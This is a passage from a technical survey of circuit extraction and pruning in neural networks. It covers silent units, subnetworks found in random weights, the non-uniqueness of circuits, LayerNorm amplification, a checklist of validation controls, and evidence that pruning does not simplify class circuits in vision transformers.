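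On a single image, many subsets of units can match the full model's output by coincidence. Thirty units have over a billion subsets. If each unit's contribution is a whole number between −10 and 10, the subsets' totals can take at most 301 values, so on average more than three million subsets share each total. Adding images quickly makes coincidences rarer, since four images already allow more combinations of totals than there are subsets. But the number of images needed grows with the number of units, and some methods fit a mask to one photograph. Matching 1,000 class probabilities is stricter than matching one logit, but VGG-16 also has 4,224 channels to choose from, compared with 30 units in this example.

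### Silent units in pruned classifiers

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, measured how often this happens with silent units. They extracted VGG-16 subnetworks for 1,000 ImageNet images, one image at a time, at 90% unit sparsity, and counted how many retained units had been silent in the full network.

To find out whether the output-preservation objective rules out such units, they built a deliberately bad pruner:

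1. Score every unit by |*a* ∂*f*/∂*a*|, the first-order estimate of how much its removal would change the output.
2. Remove the units with the lowest scores, but never one whose score is exactly zero.
3. Recompute the scores and repeat until the subnetwork is small enough.

The algorithm protects silent units, which an ordinary pruner would remove first because their scores are zero. Each removal can cause some of these silent units to fire, and about 69% of the units the algorithm kept had originally been silent. Khakzar and colleagues designed the algorithm to fail, so this figure is little evidence of how ordinary pruners behave. But it shows that a search can satisfy the objective with a subnetwork made mostly of units that the full network wasn't using.

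Distillation Guided Routing fits a gate to every channel. When the gates started at 1, about 8% of the units it kept had been silent in the full network. Starting the gates at random values between 0 and 1 made the kept units differ much more from those active in the full network.

The gates' starting values probably matter because they determine what the network computes at the first step. If every gate starts at 1, the network initially computes exactly what the full model does. A channel that is silent in the full model then outputs zero whatever its gate value, so the gate has no effect on the cross-entropy and the penalty lowers it. Random gates distort the signals from the first step, so some normally silent channels fire and some normally active ones don't. Gradient descent then repairs the output using whichever channels are active at that point. Wang and colleagues started their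 gates at 1 without discussing the choice. Khakzar and colleagues think this starting value explains why the resulting subnetworks looked meaningful.

The problem also occurs at sparsities other than 90%. An appendix to *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* repeats the count at 80% and 99%, and every method based on the pruning objective again selected some silent units.

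### Selecting units by their contribution

The alternative that Khakzar and colleagues propose involves no search over masks. They rank the units by how much each contributes in the intact network, then keep the top of the list. One version uses the first-order score above. The other uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient while a layer's activations rise together from zero to their actual values:

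$$c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha a)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

Averaging the gradient over α gives credit to channels with overlapping effects, which the first-order score can miss. In the earlier example, two channels had activations of 0.9 and the output was 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*). Both gradients were zero in the intact network, so both channels scored zero. But as α rises from 0, the output grows until α reaches about 0.56, which makes each channel's average gradient about 0.56. Each channel therefore scores 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole output.

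Both versions multiply by the unit's activation, so a silent unit always scores zero. These subnetworks therefore exclude silent units by definition, which isn't evidence that the subnetworks are right. They can also miss units that did matter. In the example with *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, removing the first unit leaves the output at 1, so its contribution measured by removal is zero, the same as the silent unit's. Its integrated gradient is also zero, because the output stays at 1 as *h*<sub>1</sub> rises from 0 to 1. Any other unit with a full backup would score zero for the same reason.

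Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that strongly activate a class output when the network uses only the selected units. For a photograph of figs, at 98% sparsity, the contribution-based subnetworks produced images with recognisable figs. The subnetworks from pruning produced images that looked like noise, except for Distillation Guided Routing started at 1. The images are striking, but they are only a few examples.

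The quantitative tests are less direct. Khakzar and colleagues turned the contribution-based subnetworks into saliency maps, removed each map's highest-ranked pixels, and retrained a classifier on the altered images. A good map should cause a large loss of accuracy, so lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.574 with integrated gradients on units, 0.741 with integrated gradients on pixels, and 0.584 with Grad-CAM, an established saliency method that needs no subnetwork. The selected units therefore seem to be connected with important pixels. But Khakzar and colleagues left out the subnetworks from pruning because they considered them unsuitable for saliency maps, so we don't know how much worse those would have done.

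### Can a silent unit matter?

The criticism of pruning rests on the premise that silent units, those with zero activation, carry no relevant information. Khakzar and colleagues argue that in a ReLU network, a positive activation indicates that a feature is present and a zero indicates that it is missing. They also prove that a silent unit has a Shapley value of zero. The Shapley value is a weighted average of the change in output when a unit joins each possible subset of the other units in its layer. When a unit joins, its activation changes from zero to its actual value. A silent unit's actual value is zero, so the output stays the same.

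This conclusion depends on using zero as the point of comparison. Suppose a stripe detector subtracts three times its activation from the logit for "horse". On a photograph of a horse, its activation is zero, which helps "horse" score higher than "zebra". If the detector's average activation is 0.5, replacing that zero with the average lowers the "horse" logit by 1.5. Compared with the average, the inactive detector does affect the output, so there is good reason to keep it in the subnetwork.

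A unit that was silent in the full network but fires in the subnetwork, like *h*<sub>2</sub> in the example, is harder to defend because it now does something it didn't do before. Counting silent units works only when inactive units output exactly zero, as they do with ReLU. Many transformers use smoother functions that rarely output zero, so for those models one has to compare the activations themselves.

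### Subnetworks of networks that nobody trained

If a search can use units that the full network didn't, it might also find a working subnetwork that training didn't create. The clearest evidence comes from networks with random weights. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze the random initial weights of small classifiers and looked for masks that would make them accurate.

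They first trained a copy of the network, found the weights that ended up large without changing sign, and kept only those weights in the untrained original. They then trained the mask directly by gradient descent on the labels. In a further version, they scaled up each layer's remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. The table gives the best test accuracies; chance is about 10%.

| Network and images | Mask from the rule | Trained mask | Trained mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
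|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

On MNIST, choosing which random weights to keep worked as well as training them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is a form of training. Their rule mostly zeroes weights that training was already shrinking, so the mask moves them in the same direction as training.

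Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) extended this to ImageNet in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* They gave every weight a score, ran the network with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and trained the scores with the straight-through estimator. A wide ResNet-50 with 70% of its weights removed had 20.6 million random weights left and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. The wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1% when trained normally. The result also depended on the distribution of the random weights. Accuracy was 73.3% when all the weights in a layer had the same size and random signs, and 67.95% when they were normally distributed.

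Ramanujan and colleagues explain this with a counting argument. If a random subnetwork has a tiny probability *q* of working, and there are *S* subnetworks, the chance that none of them works is roughly (1 − *q*)<sup>*S*</sup>. A hundred weights have about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible masks. If only one mask in 10<sup>29</sup> works, we would still expect about 13 that do, and the chance of none would be about three in a million. (This treats the masks as independent, which they aren't, because they share weights.)

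The argument also suggests that a search has the most freedom when it keeps about half of the weights. With 1,000 weights, there are about 10<sup>299</sup> ways to keep half of them and 10<sup>140</sup> ways to keep a tenth. As this predicts, accuracy in the CIFAR-10 experiments was best between 30% and 70% sparsity and worst towards either extreme. Very sparse subnetworks are therefore less likely to be products of the search, though the number of candidates is still enormous when only a tenth of the weights are kept.

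*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* turns this intuition into a theorem. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, consider any target ReLU network *F* with *l* layers and weights of limited size. They show that a random network with 2*l* layers, if it is wide enough, almost certainly contains a subnetwork *G* with

$$\sup_{\lVert x \rVert \le 1} \big|\, G(x) - F(x) \,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

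The subnetwork matches the target to within ε on every input of length at most 1, with only a constant factor more weights than the target. The proof builds each target weight from random weights that happen to have suitable values. If a target weight is 0.37 and we accept an error of 0.01, a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of being close enough. Among 500 such numbers, the chance that at least one is close enough is over 99%, and the mask removes the others.

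Removing whole neurons is less powerful than removing individual weights. For networks with one hidden layer, Malach and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to leaving the hidden neurons random and training only the last layer, which can't efficiently imitate even a single ReLU neuron. This is mildly reassuring for class circuits, which keep or drop whole nodes, but it isn't a guarantee because the proof doesn't cover deep networks.

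The effect also occurs with text. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes a translation model made by applying different masks to one layer of random weights. With trained word embeddings, the model reached 98% of the score of a small trained transformer on one translation dataset and 92% of the score of a larger one on another.

Even so, a trained network may really contain the mechanism that a search returns, and the search may find it more easily than it could build a substitute. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the search found an existing mechanism or built a substitute. To tell, one has to run the same search on a random network and see how much worse the result is.

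### Many subnetworks with the same output

Even when a trained network contains a mechanism, matching the network's output may not identify that mechanism. Méloux and colleagues took the 85 perfect subnetworks they had found in the XOR network and tried to explain each one as a combination of logic gates, assigning every retained neuron a gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found an average of 536 such explanations per subnetwork. An exact match therefore did not determine which neurons produce the output or what those neurons compute.

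The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the sparsest subnetwork doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one should reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one more node.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This fits the idea that spare capacity creates alternative explanations. A classifier with 1,000 classes may have less spare capacity than a network for XOR, although a circuit for one class can still use any part of the network.

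Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are toy networks, but they also tested a somewhat larger one that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They exhaustively searched its last few layers, which have only three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid subnetworks. Any of these could complete a valid subnetwork of the earlier layers, so adding layers in front doesn't remove the ambiguity.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Any subnetwork that reliably predicts or controls a model's answers is enough for someone who wants to do only that, whether or not it is unique, but explaining how the model reaches its answers requires a stricter criterion than matching output. The literature often does not clearly separate these purposes. For example, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as faithful if its accuracy is at most a small amount below the full model's, so a circuit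 that corrected the model's mistakes would also count as faithful.

### Circuits in weight-sparse language models

Training a network to be sparse, instead of only pruning it afterwards, might reduce the ambiguity by leaving fewer routes through the network. Gao and colleagues trained language models this way, forcing most of the weights to zero. Pruning these models gave circuits about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss, and the circuits were easy to read.

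*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated this work on three small language tasks and then checked the circuits against the models. The sparse models again had smaller circuits, clearly so on two of the tasks, and the circuits again looked interpretable. But they often didn't match what the models were doing.

The simplest check used a nonsense task. In the real task, the model reads "when", a name and an action, and should continue with "he" or "she". About 10 nodes were enough. Drori then searched for a circuit that answers "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which the model has no reason to do. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The nonsense task took three times as many nodes as the real one, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, a 30-node circuit for a real task would be weak evidence that the model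 performs the task that way. The masks that Zhang trained on a rule the vision transformer doesn't follow succeeded in much the same way.

Drori also compared what individual nodes do before and after pruning. In one circuit for the real pronoun task, the full model's attention head attends mainly to the name. The circuit has no nodes that compute where the head attends, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes are nearly zero on every word except names, but it omits an important step of the full model's computation.

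Some nodes play a different role in the circuit than in the full model. One fires positively on male names in the full model but negatively on female names in the circuit. Another separates questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. Anyone who labelled these nodes from the circuit alone would be wrong about what they do in the full model. Drori describes a few such nodes but doesn't estimate how common they are.

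#### Different seeds, different rules

In another task, the model reads a sentence such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" and should continue with "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people have opposite genders. In these sentences, a circuit can predict the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules give different answers only when both people have the same gender, and then the second rule is always wrong.

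The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of the resulting subnetworks gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, which means they followed only the wrong rule. Testing on held-out sentences like the training ones would not have revealed this.

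#### Amplification by LayerNorm

LayerNorm can make a small circuit look complete. Suppose 40 nodes each add 0.1 to the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 4, and the activations entering the final LayerNorm have a standard deviation of 8. LayerNorm divides by 8, which leaves a signal of 0.5. If only four of the nodes are kept, the signal entering LayerNorm falls to 0.4, but if the standard deviation also falls to 0.8, the signal after LayerNorm is still 0.5. The circuit then reproduces the answer, even though its four nodes supplied only a tenth of the original signal.

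Drori prevented this by making each LayerNorm in the circuit divide by the number it had used in the full model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They followed the right rule more often on same-gender sentences in the larger model, but less often in the smaller one. Drori found this surprising and suspects that the search settings for each model may have been lucky or unlucky. Fixing the scales removes only one of the ways a circuit can get the right answer while working differently from the full model.

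ResNet-50 doesn't have this problem when run normally. Its batch normalisation layers divide by constants set during training, so removing channels doesn't change the scale.

#### What Drori's results count against

Drori says these results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. A sparse model may well be easier to understand even if this method gives a misleading picture of it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this view by finding that many individual weights in sparse models have a clear explanation, far more than in ordinary models.

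The results may not apply fully to Gao and colleagues' own circuits either. They replaced missing nodes with their averages, while Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. More generally, a method that only minimizes circuit size at a given loss favors any shortcut that makes the circuit smaller.

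### A checklist

No single test catches all these failures. The two small examples from the beginning of this section already need different ones:

| Test | Keeping only the silent unit | Keeping only the fourth of five units |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output match on the original image? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it match on the other image? | Yes | No (2 instead of −1) |
| Is the retained unit's activation unchanged? | No (1 instead of 0) | Yes |
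| Does removing the unit change the full network's output? | No (it stays at 1) | Yes (from 2 to 0) |
| Does the output stay the same whichever other units are on? | Yes | No (in 14 of 16 combinations) |

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for extracting and testing circuits, reports several measures separately for the same reason. The tests below check for the failures described in this section.

- Run the same search on random weights. This catches subnetworks that the search itself created. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer keeps their sizes realistic. The size limit, the data and the number of steps should be the same, and the result to report is the gap between the two networks. Comparing the circuit with random circuits is a weaker control. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits from language models beat 100 random ones with the same number of edges, but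 a circuit for a nonsense task would probably do so too. If one does use random circuits, they should keep the same number of nodes in each part of the network, as Zhang's do.

- Search for a circuit that performs a nonsense task. This shows how much the search can build out of a model that doesn't do the task. If the nonsense circuit is about as small and accurate as the real one, the real one is poor evidence. The opposite control is a network whose mechanism is already known, such as the two compiled transformers on which Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning.

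- Repeat the search with several seeds and data orders. This catches cases where many different subnetworks fit equally well. Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient. Anani and colleagues ran their method with 40 seeds on each of 100 ImageNet classes, and the ratio of shared parts to all parts in a pair of circuits averaged 0.973. However, a method can make the same mistake every time.

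- Test on new inputs that separate rival explanations. This catches a subnetwork that follows a different rule from the full network. More inputs of the same kind are of little use here. For a class circuit, one could use animals on unusual backgrounds, and the right answer to compare with is the full network's, even when it is wrong.

- Compare each retained part's activations in the subnetwork and in the full network. This catches silent units that have started to fire and nodes that have changed their role. It is also cheap, since it takes one extra run of each network. Correlation alone would miss a change of scale, so one should also compare the values themselves.

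- Ablate the retained part and leave the rest of the full network on. This catches parts that the full network doesn't need. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did well here, since removing them left an accuracy of 0% in 69 cases and at most 0.44% in the other six. Gao and colleagues likewise found that removing their circuits severely damaged performance. A failure is harder to interpret. In the example with *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, removing either unit leaves the output at 1, so the test rejects the unit that did the work as well as the one that was silent.

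- Fix the normalisation scales at their values in the full network. This catches small signals that LayerNorm has amplified. If fidelity falls sharply when one fixes the scales of a finished circuit, the circuit depended on amplification.

- Ablate random subsets of the remaining parts instead of all of them at once. This catches cancellation. If the other parts really don't matter, the output should stay the same whichever of them are on. In the example with five units, the logit is 2 when the other four are all on or all off, and different in every other combination. A stricter version searches for the worst combination, which here is to leave on only −3 and −2, or only 4 and 1, and so move the logit by 5. That search needs limits, because with a free choice for every image it could break a sound circuit by adding up many small, irrelevant effects. Making it choose one combination for a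 whole batch of images prevents most of this.

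## What retained subnetworks show about the full model

Researchers have used sparse subnetworks to study whether a classifier's decisions are organised by class, whether pruning makes a network easier to understand, and what the removed weights did. Most of these subnetworks passed only some of the tests in the previous section's checklist, and several findings look different with a missing control added.

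### Channels that separate the classes

Distillation Guided Routing represents each image by 4,224 gate values, one for every convolutional channel of VGG-16. If the network uses different channels for different classes, images of the same class should have similar gate values. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At each layer, they clustered the images by their gate values alone and measured how well the clusters matched the true classes. The match improved from early to late layers with both clustering methods they tried. In a two-dimensional plot of the gate values, the classes were already fairly distinct by the tenth of the 13 convolutional layers.

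This pattern partly follows from the method. The gates have to reproduce the class probabilities, and late channels affect those probabilities more directly than early ones. An edge detector in the first layer is useful for almost every class, so its gate is of little use for identifying the image's class. We would therefore expect late gates to separate the classes better than early gates in any accurate classifier.

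The gates also varied within a class in ways that people could recognise. For the tench, a fish, one cluster contained side views, another contained anglers holding their catch, and a third contained photographs that were hard to classify, including one turned on its side. For 100 random classes, Wang and colleagues asked online workers which of two clusterings grouped similar-looking images better. The workers preferred gate-based clusters to those based on the network's last pooled activations by 52% to 22%, and the rest saw no difference. Against the gates of an earlier method, the Feedback network, the result was 38% to 35%, a gap too small to establish a preference with 400 answers. However, the Feedback network needs about 13 million gates for VGG-16.

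### Where adversarial images leave the path

Wang and colleagues then altered photographs in ten small steps, each pushing the network towards a chosen wrong class. They fitted gates to the original and the altered image and correlated the two sets layer by layer. They also compared the altered image's gates with those of 50 real photographs of the wrong class.

In one example, a photograph of a tabby cat was altered until the network classified it as a car wheel. In the early layers, the altered image's gates resembled those of the original. The resemblance weakened in the middle layers, and by the late layers the gates were closer to those of real car wheels. When the wrong class was "tiger cat" instead, the paths of the original and altered images hardly diverged, because the network uses many of the same channels for both kinds of cat.

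The result in the late layers was almost inevitable, because the method has to reproduce the network's answer even when it is wrong. If the network calls an image a car wheel, the subnetwork for that image has to keep the late channels that support "car wheel". The point where the gates begin to diverge is more informative, since it suggests that a tiny change to the pixels has little effect on the early layers and grows as it passes through the network.

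Wang and colleagues used this divergence to detect adversarial images. They trained detectors on the gates for real images and their altered versions, using 1, 5 or 10 images from each ImageNet class, and tested them on one new image per class and its altered version. The detectors' AUC ranged from 0.879 to 0.919, compared with 0.847 for an earlier detector based on inconsistent features. Even the best detector would rank a real and an altered image wrongly about one time in twelve.

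These figures cover only attacks aimed at a randomly assigned class, which is usually unlike the original. Wang and colleagues left out attacks without a chosen target because these mostly end in a similar class, where the gates are hard to tell apart. They also trained and tested the detector on the same kind of attack. Someone who knew about the detector could search for altered images with ordinary-looking gates, so the results don't show that it would be a reliable defence.

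### What class circuits have in common

Gates show which channels matter for a class but not how information passes between them. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) extracted circuits made of edges from two vision transformers: ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels, and OpenCLIP, trained to match images with captions. For each class, the study used up to 128 correctly classified photographs, each paired with a copy in which software had replaced the object with plausible background. Edges outside the circuit carried activations from the copy. The search tested edges one by one and dropped those that hardly affected the class's logit relative to those of competing classes.

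In ViT-B, the circuits classified images of their class almost perfectly with less than 10% of the edges. The best alternative, a gradient-based method called EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. This accuracy covers only images of the circuit's own class, so it wouldn't reveal whether a circuit assigns that class to other images too often.

Circuits for related classes shared more edges than those for unrelated ones. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for the Pembroke corgi overlapped most with those for other dogs, such as the Cardigan corgi, while the revolver circuit was closest to those for rifles. But when Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for the same class from different samples of images, only 60 to 80% of the edges found in either circuit were in both. They attribute this to redundancy in the model, with several overlapping sets of edges able to do the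 same job. Testing edges one at a time could also cause some of the variation, because whether an edge seems necessary depends on which others have already been removed.

Zhang found a similar but small effect in circuits made of nodes. In the unpruned DeiT-III, circuits for two classes from the same group, such as birds or vehicles, overlapped only 0.023 more than circuits for classes from different groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The nodes that each appear in at least 90% of the class circuits form a shared core, which contains 2.66% of all nodes. This core is about 18% the size of an average circuit and 14 times as large as the core that random circuits of the same sizes would share, so the classes don't have separate compartments in this model.

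Żukowska and colleagues also tested whether changing a circuit changes the model's behaviour as expected. OpenCLIP often misclassifies a photograph if someone pastes the name of another object onto it. The researchers extracted circuits for 13 such words and, for each component, estimated the direction in which the text shifted its activations. Removing these directions from the activations cut the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8% for large text, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. For another style of overlaid text, the same change lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 57.1% to 49.9%.

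Random circuits of the same size didn't give this protection, so the extracted circuits must contain much of the path by which the text affects the answer. They don't have to contain all of it, because blocking one essential part of the path is enough to stop the effect.

### Are the units easier to interpret?

Pruning might make a network easier to understand by removing clutter, or harder by forcing the remaining parts to do several jobs at once. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested both ideas on ResNet-50 using network dissection. This method marks the regions of an image where a unit is unusually active and compares them with regions that people have labelled with colours, textures, objects and scenes. A unit counts as interpretable if its regions and those for some label share more than 5% of their combined area, a low threshold that still allows the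 two to be mostly different.

Frankle and Bau pruned three networks with the lottery ticket procedure, except that they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. They then examined 2,048 units near the end of each network. The number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts stayed about the same up to 83.2% sparsity. Both then declined gradually, starting at about the sparsity where accuracy began to fall. Concepts for objects and scenes fluctuated more than those for colours and textures, and were more likely to disappear at extreme sparsity.

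Frankle and Bau conclude that weights that can be pruned without reducing accuracy are also unnecessary for this kind of interpretability. Removing them didn't make the units any easier to interpret.

The total number of interpretable units can stay stable while individual units change. At 89% sparsity, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those recognised the same concept as before, so only a little over half of the original interpretable units kept their concept. Some of this change may come from retraining the network almost from the start rather than from removing weights, and Frankle and Bau report no unpruned network retrained in the same way for comparison.

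### Saliency maps and concepts

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) found less stable results in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, using a smaller network and an easier task. They pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, to sparsities from 10% to 70%. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%, compared with 84.2% before pruning.

The saliency maps were tested by removing the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. A faster fall suggests that the network relied on those pixels. Maps from plain gradients improved most at 20% sparsity. Maps from integrated gradients hardly changed up to 20%, but improved above 30% and did best at 50 to 70%.

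Suwal and colleagues also used CRAFT, a method that finds recurring patterns in a network's activations and estimates how much each affects the answer. For the parachute class, the unpruned network's main concepts were brightly coloured canopies and patches of sky. Light pruning kept these concepts fairly distinct, but from 30% sparsity they increasingly mixed with water, folds of cloth and other textures. At 70%, the top concept still showed parachutes, but most of the others were mixed or irrelevant.

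Frankle and Bau found no such deterioration until accuracy fell. The two results may be compatible, because network dissection is applied to single units, while CRAFT is used to find patterns across many units. However, Suwal and colleagues judged the concepts by eye and for only one class, so their result is weaker evidence than Frankle and Bau's counts from three networks.

Cassano and colleagues judged saliency maps by whether they fall on the labelled object. One of their scores is the share of a map's total relevance that lies inside the object's outline. The other ranks the pixels, takes as many from the top as the object covers, and counts how many lie inside it. They compared four ImageNet classifiers:

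| Network | Effect of pruning on the maps | Sparsity at which maps and accuracy both improved |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Steady or better as accuracy falls | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | Steady or better as accuracy falls | 25.8% |
| SwinV2, a vision transformer | Mostly worse, with gains for Grad-CAM at 87.5–98.5% | 50%, but only for some scores |
| ViT-B/32 | Worse for integrated gradients, stable for attention maps | None |

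The contrast between convolutional networks and transformers rests on only two networks of each kind. The joint improvements are even weaker evidence. With several scores measured at many sparsities, one could easily occur by chance, and each round of pruning also included another full training schedule, which may itself have improved the scores. A map can also highlight the object when the classifier is using the wrong feature of it. In one example, a pruned ResNet-50 classified a tench as a Komodo dragon while its maps emphasised the fish's scales.

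Cassano and colleagues also cite a study of GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, in which von Rad and Seuffert found no significant relationship between the pruning rate and a measure of how interpretable the units are. The image studies therefore don't support a general claim that pruning clarifies what a network's parts do.

### Separating pruning from retraining

Zhang's study adds a control that these studies don't report. It finetunes an unpruned copy of the network in the same way as the pruned ones. This control changes how to interpret several measures.

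Zhang tested how well individual units distinguish a class from the others, using the 50 units in DeiT-III's last block that mattered most to each class's logit. Their average score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.853 in the original model and 0.791 in a 70%-sparse model recovered by training on labels. This drop isn't evidence that pruning damaged the units, because finetuning without pruning lowered the score further, to 0.773. The pruned model's small advantage over this finetuned control isn't general, since in DeiT-B, an older transformer, the pruned model scored lower than the control.

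Zhang also trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features distinguished the classes slightly less well after finetuning, and even less well after pruning. The autoencoders also reconstructed the finetuned and pruned models' activations less accurately, which may partly explain why the features were worse.

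Saliency maps needed another control. Zhang deleted pixels in the order a map ranked them and recorded the model's average confidence. A lower average normally means a better map. In the table, the pruned models recovered on labels.

| | Original | Finetuned only | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels deleted in the map's order | 0.216 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.084 |
| Pixels deleted in random order | 0.394 | 0.385 | 0.317 | 0.093 |
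| Advantage of the map | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The second row shows that the pruned models lose confidence whichever pixels are deleted. At 90% sparsity, deleting pixels in the map's order lowered confidence hardly more than deleting them in random order, so the large improvement in the first row is weak evidence that pruning improves the maps. This general loss of confidence could also explain the improvements that Suwal and colleagues found, since they compared the pruned networks with the unpruned one but did not test random deletion.

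### More modular weights

Units and saliency maps show only part of a computation. A network might have equally obscure units but a simpler arrangement of them, for instance if pruning separated its weights into groups that work independently. Zhang measured this by treating each MLP block as a graph, in which the units are points and the absolute values of the weights are connections. An algorithm divides the graph into 12 groups, *V*<sub>1</sub> to *V*<sub>12</sub>, with strong connections inside each group. The cut then measures how much connection weight leaves the groups:

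$$\text{cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(V_i, \bar V_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(V_i)}$$

The numerator is the weight of the connections between group *i* and the rest of the graph, and the denominator is the total connection weight of the group's units. Sparse graphs are easier to divide, so Zhang also computed the cut for copies with each weight matrix shuffled. The modularity gap is the average cut of the shuffled copies minus the real cut.

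The gap was 0.27 in both the original and the finetuned control. Pruning with Wanda doubled it to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and raised it to 1.03 at 90%. These relative increases are large, but the gap was small to begin with. Averaged over 12 groups, a gap of 0.27 means that each group sends about 2 percentage points less of its weight outside the group than expected by chance. This difference grows to about 4.5 points at 70% sparsity and 9 points at 90%.

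Zhang then shuffled only the surviving weights among their own positions. The gap at 70% sparsity fell from 0.54 to 0.33, so most of the added modularity comes from which weights are missing rather than from the values of those that remain.

### Class circuits are no smaller

If modular weights made decisions simpler, each decision should use fewer nodes, or at least share fewer with other decisions. To test this, Zhang used the mask search described earlier to extract circuits for 100 ImageNet classes from the original DeiT-III, the finetuned control and several pruned versions.

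To compare circuits at equal kappa, Zhang trimmed the circuits for each class to match the lowest kappa among the compared models. For the American alligator class, the original model's circuit had a kappa of 0.72, and the lowest was 0.68. Trimming the original model's circuit to match reduced it from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes.

| Model | Modularity gap | Average circuit, share of nodes | Classes with a smaller circuit than in the original | Shared core divided by circuit size |
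|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 15.0% | | 0.177 |
| 70% sparsity, distillation | 0.55 | 15.6% | 30 of 100 | 0.181 |
| 70% sparsity, labels | 0.54 | 15.8% | 31 of 100 | 0.184 |
| 90% sparsity, distillation | 1.03 | 15.9% | 35 of 100 | 0.196 |
| 90% sparsity, labels | 1.03 | 15.8% | 32 of 100 | 0.197 |

In every pruned model, the circuits were larger than in the original by about 400 to 600 of the model's 74,160 nodes, and the 95% intervals for the differences excluded zero. The increase is small and matters less than the finding that pruning didn't shrink the circuits. Pruning didn't make decisions more separate either. Relative to circuit size, the shared core hardly changed at 70% sparsity and was about 11% larger at 90%. Related classes still overlapped slightly more than others, by the same amount as before.

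Finetuning explains only part of the growth in circuit size. When Zhang separately matched the original, the control and the 70%-sparse label-trained model, finetuning added 0.24 percentage points and pruning added another 0.58. Pruning by magnitude enlarged the circuits more than pruning with Wanda did, leaving them 2.12 points larger than the original's.

The pruned models' circuits contain far fewer weights only because the models themselves do. At 70% and 90% sparsity, the label-trained models' circuits held 24.2% and 24.9% of the surviving weights, while the original model's circuits held 22.8% of all its weights. Pruning removed connections throughout the model without simplifying its decisions, so comparing circuits by their number of weights would be misleading.

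Zhang tested whether pruning had enlarged the circuits by spreading information about each class over more units. Small classifiers that had to recognise a class from the activations of eight units did about as well in the early blocks of the 70%-sparse model as in the finetuned control, so the information there had not become noticeably more spread out.

#### How firm the result is

Zhang repeated the comparison with other sparsity penalties, at fixed levels of kappa, with only attention heads and MLP units as nodes, and in DeiT-B. None of these checks showed a clear reduction in circuit size. When LayerNorm could amplify the remaining activations, the distilled models' circuits were 0.18 and 2.32 points smaller than the original's, though both intervals included zero. The evidence that pruning slightly enlarges circuits therefore depends on preventing this amplification, but pruning didn't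 clearly shrink circuits with or without it.

Replacing nodes with their average activations may also exaggerate the size of pruned circuits, because it degrades pruned models more than unpruned ones. When Zhang used activations from another image instead, the 70%-sparse distilled model's circuits were still 1.09 points larger than the original model's on 20 classes, but the difference for the 90%-sparse model fell to 0.18 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

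Both of Zhang's models are vision transformers trained on ImageNet labels, and pruning removed individual weights from both. Removing whole heads or channels might give a different result. The intervals reflect variation between classes, not between repeated runs of pruning, recovery or extraction.

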